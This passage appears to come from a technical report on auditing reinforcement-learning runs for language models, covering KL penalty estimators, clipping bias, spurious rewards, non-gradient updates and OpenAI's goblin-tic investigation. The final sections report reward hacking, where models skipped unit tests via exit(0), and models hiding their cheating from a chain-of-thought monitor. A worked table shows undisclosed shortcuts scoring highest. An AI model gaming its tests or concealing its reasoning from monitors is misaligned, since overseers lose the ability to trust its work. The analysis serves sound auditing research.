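Now suppose answer A has a reward of 1, answer B has a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. The intended objective, E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), is highest when π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The odds of A against B are then e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so B has a probability of about 0.005%.

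With K3 in the loss, the run maximises E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π) instead. Tang and Munos give the best policy as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Here λ is about 1.0525, so A gets 0.05/0.0525, or 95.2%, and B gets 0.05/1.0525, or 4.8%. The unrewarded answer is about a thousand times as likely as the intended objective would leave it. With K1 in the loss there is no penalty on average, and the best policy never gives B at all.

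The gap widens as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, K3 in the loss still gives B a probability of about 0.5%, while the intended objective gives it less than 1 in 10⁴³. A developer who lowers β to let the reward dominate will get a much smaller change than the formula in the paper suggests.

An auditor may not be able to tell from the finished model which penalty the run used. The best policy gives B a probability of 4.8% both with K3 in the loss at β = 0.1 and with the intended penalty at β of about 0.33. A third answer with a reward of 0.5 would distinguish the two, provided that training had converged. If the reference gives all three answers equal probability, the intended penalty makes the ratio of the best answer's probability to the middle one's equal to the ratio of the middle one's to the worst one's. With K3 in the loss at β = 0.1, those ratios are about 15 and 2.

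### When code penalises one token at a time

So far a whole answer has counted as a single draw, but libraries usually compute the estimate for each token and add up the results. The sum is a valid estimate of the KL between two distributions over whole answers, because that KL equals the expected sum of the KLs at each token. However, the gradient of the sum can differ from the gradient of the KL, because each token also affects which tokens can follow it.

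Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Let" and half with "Using", just as the reference does. After "Let" it continues exactly like the reference, but after "Using" its continuation has a KL of 2 from the reference. The total KL is 1, and the model could lower it by opening with "Using" less often. A token-level penalty does not encourage this, even with K2, because the model already matches the reference at the opening token. The correct gradient multiplies each token's ∇ log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer, whereas the token-level version uses only the token's own log-ratio.

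Token-level K3 combines this error with the change from reverse to forward KL. It pulls each next-token distribution towards the reference under the forward KL, but in contexts sampled from π, whereas the forward KL over whole answers would use contexts sampled from π_ref. According to Tang and Munos, this update is not even a partial gradient of any existing KL between whole answers, and such an update need not be the gradient of any objective.

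The practical effect depends on how far training moves the model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced much the same trade-off between reward and KL, probably because the two KLs are nearly equal when a model stays close to its reference. K1 in the loss moved the model furthest for a given reward, whatever the value of β. In another experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two started far apart. Token-level K3 did little to reduce KL(π‖π_ref). The token-level version of the correct gradient reduced it, and the whole-answer version did so faster. Tang and Munos think these errors may affect open-source libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct, as well as papers that copied GRPO's loss.

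### Four placements tested on language models

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with five answers per problem, fresh samples for every update, and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They tested the models on two sets of maths problems and, outside the training domain, on multiple-choice questions in college physics, chemistry and biology.

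| Placement | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

Training with K1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, and in the stable runs it did. However, the extra noise destabilised Llama at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper describes its run at 0.1 as both stable and unstable. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapses under K3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The sign reversal in the two-answer example suggests a more specific cause, which is that the penalty can drive the model away from its reference.

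Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better models than K3 in the loss at β = 0.05. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6.21% on maths, the training domain, and 19.06% on the science questions. Llama gained more on maths (15.94%) than on science (3.65%), so the results don't show that the correct gradient generally helps most outside the training domain.

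Shah and colleagues take this as evidence for using unbiased gradients by default. But part of the gap may reflect the strength of the penalty. In the two-answer example, K3 in the loss at β = 0.1 ended where the correct penalty would end at β = 0.33, and in these experiments larger values of β lowered scores under both placements. Two runs with the same β may therefore have penalties of different strengths. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no KL penalty did best.

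Adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss provided another check on the theory, because it restores the complete gradient for either estimator. In the two-answer example, K3's −0.202 and 0.400 add up to the correct 0.198. Qwen models trained this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1 outperformed the one trained with K3 only in the loss, and using K3 in both places gave the best results on the science questions.

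Large training runs often keep sampling while the parameters change, so the answers come from out-of-date copies of the model. In that case, none of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 this way on an arithmetic puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but became unstable with either of the other placements or with no penalty. A biased penalty can therefore still be useful, but an auditor who recorded it as KL(π‖π_ref) would be describing a different objective.

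### How clipping biases an update

Write A for a token's advantage weight and ρ for the ratio π(token)/π_old(token), where π_old is the model that produced the batch of answers. A run that reuses its batches with clipping maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the gradient vanishes if A is positive and ρ is above 1.2, or if A is negative and ρ is below 0.8. In all other cases it is the ordinary A∇ρ.

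Random rewards isolate the effect of this rule. If a coin toss decides each reward, the weights and the unclipped gradient average to zero for every answer. But once a token's ratio rises above 1.2, clipping discards the updates that would raise it further and keeps those that would lower it, so the token's probability falls on average. Below 0.8, clipping keeps only the updates that raise the ratio. The expected update is then no longer zero, and it pushes probabilities back towards the range around π_old.

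The clipping range is wider for common tokens. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pushes this token down. A token with probability 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. The paper argues that over many updates this asymmetry concentrates the model on what it already tends to do.

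### Training on random rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and replaced the usual correctness reward with weaker or meaningless ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain after 300 steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
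| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

When a coin toss decides the reward, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so the coded objective is flat. Reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. With a probability of zero, training changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

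Shao and colleagues base their explanation on the Qwen maths models' tendency to answer with code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it. About 61% of these answers were correct, against 35% or fewer of those without code. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to more than 90%. If clipping favours common behaviour, and that behaviour tends to produce correct answers, scores rise without any information from the reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote code in this setting. A version of OLMo wrote it 98% of the time but did better without it.

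Part of this explanation has experimental support. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. So writing more code can raise the Qwen model's score, but it is less certain that clipping caused it to write more code.

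To test that, they either turned clipping off in the loss or changed the batch sizes so that each batch served only one update and no ratio could leave the range. Neither change produced a robust improvement. But the batch-size runs also made only an eighth as many updates, which could account for their flat scores. The runs with clipping turned off in the loss varied widely with the random seed, and some improved. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, presented the mechanism as a hypothesis. The revised abstract of February 2026 states more firmly that the clipping bias can amplify such habits.

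### Disputes over the explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. They repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the same main settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping narrowed the range of the model's outputs, and the range widened when they turned clipping off, but scores could rise in either case.

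They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This is weaker evidence against the clipping account than it appears. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, while the correction may point in a steady direction. Accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of samples, while a steady correction grows in proportion to the number of samples, so a correction one-seventeenth as large would match the noise after about 300 independent samples. The true ratio may be far above 17, which would delay this. The unclipped runs that improved are harder to reconcile with the clipping account, although Shao and colleagues also saw some of those and attributed them to chance.

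Chen and colleagues propose that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is on the training problems. Random rewards take less weight away from correct answers when most of the model's answers are already correct. With 16 answers per problem, the average loss is 4 units of weight when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but it doesn't explain why they improve, because the expected total weight on the correct answers is zero in both cases.

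To support their proposal, they report that a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. Gains also appeared with clipping on. The Llama results show that the effect is not confined to Qwen. However, Chen and colleagues say that this Llama's base model and teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500 during training, so memorization could still be a cause.

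The other main explanation is memorization. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of work on faulty graders, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that had not leaked into the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues also found a clear advantage for correct rewards on the 2025 AIME, a competition whose questions postdate all the models in the original study. The other rewards changed scores there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

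Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no extra training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to prompts, and Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score. As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

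Whichever side of the dispute is right, a rise in benchmark scores does not establish that the run optimised correctness, or that its reward carried any information. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with meaningless rewards as a diagnostic control. If the same code, model and prompts produce most of the gain when rewards are assigned by coin toss, the original reward does not explain that part of the gain.

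### Checking the code and the logs

A stop-gradient (`detach` in PyTorch) leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant during differentiation. One correct way to write the penalty is to multiply log π(y) by the log-ratio, with a stop-gradient around the log-ratio. Leaving out the stop-gradient doesn't change the loss value, but training then also rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly. In the example with A at 0.9, this would double the pull towards the reference.

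A factor that always prints as 1 can be essential to the gradient. On the first update after sampling, the ratio π/π_old equals 1 for every token, so multiplying the KL estimate by it leaves the estimate's value unchanged. But the ratio's derivative is ∇ log π, so the multiplication adds the missing term E[K ∇ log π] to the gradient. A reviewer who deleted the factor as redundant would therefore change the objective. Shah and colleagues attribute this correction, which applies to the token-level KL, to Zhang and colleagues.

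A single setting, such as `use_kl_in_reward` in the veRL library, may determine where the penalty is applied, and an auditor can learn little from the estimator's name without knowing that setting. If the auditor can run the code, doing so is more reliable than reading it. The two-answer model is small enough to run through the library's own loss function, and the average gradient should be 0.198.

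The auditor also needs to know which copy of the model produced each answer, because the derivations above assume fresh samples from π. If the answers come from another distribution that covers everything the reference can produce, K2 and K3 in the loss are both still minimized where π equals π_ref, but their gradients before that point are no longer those of the two KLs. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 causes a similar mismatch unless the code applies the temperature to its log-probabilities too.

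A plausible KL curve in the logs is poor evidence that the penalty works. In the table for the two-answer model, K1 and K3 both give the correct 0.368, while the gradient ranges from −0.202 to 0.400. The logged value can also be wrong. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that an average of K1 over a few samples can be negative, although a true KL never is. With four samples from the model that gives A with probability 0.9, this happens about 5% of the time.

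K3 is never negative, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. For example, the policy that maximises the intended objective at β = 0.1 gives B a probability of about 0.005%, and its true KL from the reference is 0.69. K3 is 0.19 for answer A and about 11,000 for answer B. If a log averages K3 over 1,000 answers sampled from this policy, there is about a 96% chance that none of them is B, in which case the logged value is 0.19.

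An auditor with the checkpoints and the reference model can recompute the KL more reliably. Amini and colleagues recommend sampling answers from the model, calculating the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, and adding up the results. This estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than K1's. For the two-answer model, it would be 0.69 every time.

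## Update rules that are not the gradient of any objective

Davis and Recht found GRPO's objective by integrating its expected update. This method works only if the expected update is the gradient of some function, and a token-level KL penalty is enough to break that condition. When that condition fails, an auditor has no single natural objective to report. The run may still steadily increase some function, even though the update is not that function's gradient.

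### The symmetry test

Suppose that a model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and that its update field F is smooth. If F is the gradient of a function f, its components are F₁ = ∂f/∂θ₁ and F₂ = ∂f/∂θ₂. Differentiating F₁ by θ₂ gives the same result as differentiating F₂ by θ₁, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. A gradient must therefore satisfy

∂F₁/∂θ₂ = ∂F₂/∂θ₁

If an update rule F is the gradient of an objective, its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ, is symmetric. This means that for any two parameters, a small change in the second alters the update to the first by as much as the same change in the first alters the update to the second. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere near a point, F is the gradient of some objective near that point.

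If f is the height of a landscape and F is its slope, adding up the slope along a path gives the total climb, which must be the same for every path between the same two points. The field F = (−θ₂, θ₁) is not the slope of any function. Its cross-derivatives are −1 and 1, and they would be equal if F were a gradient. F pushes the parameters in circles around the origin, so f would have to rise all the way round a circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

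### A missing discount factor

Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps after the start by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the gradient of this discounted objective, the action at step t is weighted by the discounted sum of rewards from that step onwards, multiplied by γᵗ because the step itself comes t steps after the start. Programs commonly keep the discounted sum but leave out the γᵗ multiplier. Nota and Thomas (2020) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that for any γ below 1, the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

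Their example has two decisions. In the first state, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The model takes the useful action with probability p₁ = σ(θ₁) in the first state and p₂ = σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ is now the logistic function. The reward comes one step after the first action, so that action's weight includes a factor of γ and the second action's weight does not. The expected update is

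F = (γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂))

The cross-derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and γ = 0.9, they are 0.05625 and 0.0625. The line integral of F also depends on the path. If both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the integral is 0.54 when p₁ rises first and 0.524 when p₂ rises first.

In a second example, the same omission leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in every state, and γ is 0, so each action is weighted only by its immediate reward. At the first step, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while B gives 2 and leads to −100. Always choosing A maximizes both the discounted objective, which includes only the first reward, and the total reward, which is 99. But A's immediate reward is 2 higher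 than B's at the first step and 4 lower at the second, so the expected update is −2p(1 − p). As a result, p falls towards 0 and the total reward approaches −99. The outer factor would have given the second step no weight, and p would have risen.

The symmetry test would not catch this error, because with one parameter every smooth update field is a gradient. This one is the gradient of −2p, so the run has an effective objective, but it is the reverse of the intended one. Nota and Thomas point out that long tasks can produce similar failures even when γ is 0.99 or higher.

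Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. All eight omitted the outer factor, but only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned this, and two falsely claimed that their update was the gradient of a particular function. An auditor who copied the objective from either of those two papers would repeat the mistake. An October 2026 revision clarifies that the theorem covers the plain update with fresh samples. The theorem does not settle the question for complete algorithms such as PPO, which is the source of GRPO's clipping rule and optimises a separate function on each batch.

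### Functions that rise anyway

An effective objective only has to rise, so a run can have one even if its update field fails the symmetry test. In the two-state example, let f = p₁^γ · p₂. Its gradient is

∇f = (γ p₁^(γ−1) σ′(θ₁) p₂, p₁^γ σ′(θ₂))

Multiplying both components by p₁^(1−γ) gives F exactly. This multiplier is positive, so F always points in the direction in which f rises fastest. At γ = 0, f is p₂, and the run never trains the first action.

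With two parameters, a positive multiplier of this kind exists near any point where F is not zero, but with three or more it may not. For example, F = (−y, x, 1) moves the parameters x, y and z upward in a spiral. If F were a multiple of some function's gradient, it would be perpendicular to that function's level surfaces, and therefore to its own curl, a vector that measures local rotation. But the curl is (0, 0, 2) and its dot product with F is 2, so F is not a multiple of any gradient, even though the height z rises at every step.

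McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux give a more general condition in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*. Under mild assumptions, if f rises wherever F is not zero, then F = L∇f for some positive-definite matrix L, meaning that v·Lv > 0 for every non-zero v. Conversely, any F of this form makes f rise, because the rate of increase is ∇f·L∇f.

Preconditioning, which multiplies a gradient by such a matrix to speed up training, therefore preserves the objective even though the product is usually not a gradient. The two-state example is a case of preconditioning because F is the gradient of p₁p₂, the probability of earning the reward, with the first component multiplied by γ. For any γ above 0, the missing factor slows the training of the first action but does not make the run lower the probability of earning the reward.

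The common optimiser Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which is roughly preconditioning by a diagonal matrix. The guarantee that preconditioned steps point downhill on average can fail if the scaling depends on the same noisy sample as the gradient. Suppose a parameter's sampled gradient is 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The signs of the samples average +0.8, so an optimiser that used only the signs would move the parameter in the wrong direction on average.

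Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that the matrix can always be chosen to be symmetric, and calculate how much it must distort the gradient. If the update makes an angle ψ with the gradient of f, the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest is at least (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|). This lower bound is about 14 at 60 degrees and 13,000 at 89 degrees. At 89 degrees f still rises, but most of the update is perpendicular to its gradient.

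It is easy to find some function that rises, because F changes little over a short distance, so F(θ₀)·θ rises near any point θ₀ where F is not zero. The auditor should therefore start with a function of interest f, such as accuracy, and check whether F·∇f is positive at the saved checkpoints. In the worst-return example, this product is negative at every value of p, so the check would expose the error that the symmetry test misses.

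### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton proposed in 1988, is a long-used method whose update has no objective of its own. It trains a value function V(s) to predict the discounted reward still to come from state s. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the program adjusts V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′). It treats the target as fixed, although the target depends on the same parameters as V(s). According to *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019), the update is not the gradient of the squared prediction error or of any other function, but each step follows the gradient of a squared error whose target uses the old parameters.

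Suppose a process loops through states 1, 2 and 3 in order, with a separate parameter for each state's prediction. Raising the prediction for state 2 raises the target for state 1, but raising the prediction for state 1 doesn't change the target for state 2, because state 2 leads to state 3. The cross-derivatives of the average update are therefore γ/3 for state 1's update with respect to state 2's prediction, and 0 for the reverse. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) derives the Jacobian for general value functions, including neural networks, where the same mismatch appears as a term that multiplies gradients at two successive states.

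Temporal difference learning works well when predictions are linear in the parameters and states are sampled from the process itself, the setting studied in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020). The expected update is then B(θ − θ*), where θ* is the point at which the expected update is zero and B is a matrix that need not be symmetric. Replacing B with the average of B and its transpose would make the update the gradient of a quadratic function without changing the rate of progress towards θ*. The squared distance to θ* therefore shrinks, and its negative counts as an effective objective, although an auditor cannot calculate it without first finding θ*. With non-linear predictions, such as those of neural networks, the method can diverge.

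### How far language models are affected

GRPO and REINFORCE usually give every token in an answer the same advantage weight, which amounts to γ = 1. The outer discount factor is then also 1, so omitting it has no effect. Some runs do discount, however. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to improve GPU code over several turns and scored each turn by a discounted sum or maximum over later turns. If a program uses the sum as the turn's weight without the outer factor, it makes the update that Nota and Thomas analysed.

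*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that this update equals the gradient of the undiscounted return plus an error of at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ approaches 1 fast enough as the step size shrinks, the run has the usual convergence guarantees for the undiscounted return. The constant grows with the length of the episode, so the error can be large even when γ is close to 1. For example, in a 10,000-token answer with a reward at the end, γ = 0.999 gives the first token about 1/22,000 of the last token's weight.

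Normalisation can break the symmetry without doing much harm. GRPO's division preserves it, because each prompt's rescaling factor depends only on that prompt's success rate. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives this factor. If the code instead subtracts each prompt's average reward and divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, the factor depends on every prompt's success rate, and the symmetry generally fails. But all the prompts share the same positive factor, so in a large batch the total success rate still rises.

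The effect is probably more important in on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates answers and a teacher model scores each token. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, lists Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using it. Like a token-level KL penalty, the usual update ignores how well the two models agree on later tokens, as *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) explains. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) calls this update a semi-gradient, a term also used in temporal-difference learning. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) equates it with setting γ to 0 and concludes that in general it does not follow the gradient of any well-defined objective.

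Developers accept this error because the full gradient is noisy. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives worst-case bounds on the variance that grow with the square of the answer's length for the token-level update and with the fourth power for the full gradient. In a toy experiment, a model trained with the full gradient drifted instead of moving consistently towards its target.

If every context had its own parameters, the token-level update would reduce the disagreement with the teacher in each context that the student reaches. Any sum of these disagreements with fixed weights would then fall, so its negative would be an effective objective. Real networks share parameters between contexts, so reducing the disagreement in one context can increase it in another, as in the worst-return example. It is unclear whether this happens often in practice.

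Stale samples cause a different difficulty, because the update depends on the older parameters that generated them as well as on the current ones. While a program reuses one batch with fixed weights, it follows the gradient of a function defined by that batch. Over the whole run, however, two runs can pass through the same parameters with different histories and then move in different directions, so the updates are not the gradient of any function of the current parameters alone.

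Retraining the grader during the run can leave the run with no effective objective. Suppose the model's style has one parameter θ, the grader has one parameter φ, and the score is θφ. Training the model to raise its score changes θ in proportion to φ. If the developers keep retraining the grader to mark down whatever the model currently does, φ changes in proportion to −θ. The two parameters then move in circles, so no fixed function of them rises throughout. The auditor could report an objective only for each stretch between grader updates. Retraining the grader on new human ratings need not cause this cycling, but the auditor would still need every version of the grader.

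### Testing the symmetry numerically

An auditor can test whether the Jacobian of the expected update is symmetric without computing the full matrix, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. Let J be the Jacobian, and let u and v be two random directions in parameter space. Then u·Jv measures how much a small step along v changes the update along u. If the update is a gradient, this equals v·Ju. To estimate Jv, the auditor shifts the parameters by εv and by −εv, measures the expected update at both settings, and divides the difference by 2ε. Estimating Ju the same way brings the total to four measurements per pair of directions.

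The program must sample fresh answers at every setting. If it keeps the same answers and weights, it differentiates an ordinary function twice, so the test always passes.

This version needs many episodes because dividing by 2ε magnifies the sampling noise. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, detecting the asymmetry of 0.00625 at three standard errors would take about a million episodes per measurement, or four million in total.

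There is a cheaper way if the token weights are fixed numbers once the program has sampled an answer. Let s be the gradient of log π for the whole answer and g the answer's contribution to the update, which is the weighted sum of its token gradients. Then

u·Jv − v·Ju = E[(u·g)(v·s) − (v·g)(u·s)]

The second derivatives of log π cancel because they are symmetric. The auditor needs two gradients per answer but doesn't have to shift the parameters. In the two-state example, about 27 episodes give the same precision as the four million. If all the tokens share one weight that depends only on the answer, as in plain REINFORCE, g is a multiple of s and the right-hand side is zero for every sample, so the update rule always passes.

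In a large model, random directions will probably miss an asymmetry that involves only a few parameters. The auditor can also test directions that matter to the audit, such as the update itself and the gradient of the stated objective. A clear failure at one checkpoint proves that the update field is not a gradient, but a pass covers only the directions and checkpoint tested.

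## What the reward signal paid for, as shown by graders and training logs

The formulas so far have treated the reward r as a number that the code receives from outside. The policy gradient needs no other information about the reward, so an auditor can read the update rule correctly, conclude that a run maximised E[r], and still not know which answers r favoured. Many graders are language models that developers train on human preferences or prompt with a rubric. The update line contains only a call to such a grader, and which answers the grader scores highly is encoded somewhere in its billions of parameters.

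An auditor can misread even a short, clear grader. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al.) describes an OpenAI training run on coding tasks in which unit tests determined the reward. The model learned to call `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run, or to raise an exception that skipped them. Each trick spread to nearly every training environment before staff patched the bugs. Someone reading the reward code would have concluded that it rewarded passing all the tests, but the run also rewarded programs that avoided them.

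The auditor also needs to know what input the grader received. Developers often want a reward r(x, y) that depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. If the program that assembles the grader's input includes the whole transcript, the reward becomes r(x, c, y), where c is the reasoning the model writes before it answers, but the update line stays the same. Two samples with identical answers can then receive different rewards because of their reasoning, and the run trains the model to write reasoning that scores well.

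### The goblin investigation

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, staff checked it for verbal tics. They included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

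Use of the words rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time they clustered in conversations where the user had selected a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The clustering helped the investigators decide where to look, but it could not show that training caused the goblin mentions. Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, which might lead it to mention goblins without any reward for doing so. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask about different things than other users do.

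OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs to the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored outputs with either word higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This paired comparison suits the way such runs learn. GRPO, for instance, uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηr), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Let d be the average reward of answers with the word minus that of answers without it. For small η, the odds of the word appearing grow by a factor of about exp(ηd) per step. With η = 1 and d = 0.02, 200 steps multiply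 the odds by about 55, so a word that began in one answer in 1,000 ends up in about one in 19.

The calculation doesn't depend on why answers containing "goblin" scored higher. They may have scored higher because they were more playful, and playful answers may have been more likely to use the word. To test whether the grader responded to the word itself, an auditor could replace "goblin" with a neutral noun, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and grade it again. OpenAI's account doesn't include this test, but it does mention that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, which suggests that the reward favoured a style rather than a particular word. If so, a model trained on the data with the goblins deleted could still develop a tic for another creature.

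The 76.2% figure is also limited because it is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the uplift. The smallest sample that gives 76.2% is 16 positive datasets out of 21. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more would come out positive about 1.3% of the time. Among ten rewards, at least one would do as well by luck about one time in eight. However, the clustering had already pointed to Nerdy, so this reward was not an arbitrary pick.

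### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. The investigators found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion under both conditions during training. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other answers. This is plausible because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. But a second cause acting on both conditions, such as another reward that favored whimsical answers less strongly, would also produce similar increases.

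A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes the tic more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become training data, and the next round of training makes it more common still. The search shows that the tic could have spread this way, but not how much of it did.

Usage after the fixes is also inconclusive. Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but that changed only the prompts the model received, not its parameters. GPT-5.5, which never launched with Nerdy, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, which is good evidence that the prompt was not the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it could not test the remedy.

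The most direct test would be to restart training from the same checkpoint with only the Nerdy reward removed. OpenAI reports no such run. It removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a drop in goblin mentions in later models would not show which change caused it. The evidence supports the claim that the Nerdy reward favoured outputs with goblins, and makes it likely that this reward caused the rise in goblin mentions in Nerdy conversations. The explanation for their spread beyond those conversations is a reasonable inference that nobody has tested by retraining. Whether the model had come to seek reward itself is a separate question that requires tests on the finished model.

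### Graders that saw the model's reasoning

The goblin reward came from a grader with an unexpected preference. In several other runs, the grader received text that the developers had meant to withhold.

Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In tests by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that saw the reasoning caught 95% of the cases where a model used either of the two test-skipping tricks, against 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. They then made a reasoning monitor part of the reward for training a smaller model. A little of this training produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. After more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

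Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, because it often fails. The developers subtract a penalty whenever the grader detects a shortcut, and it detects 90% of the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning and 20% of the others.

| Behaviour | Average reward, no penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
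| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The policy that maximises this reward takes shortcuts and does not disclose them, even though the reward might be labelled "penalise shortcuts". The honest attempt would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 3.

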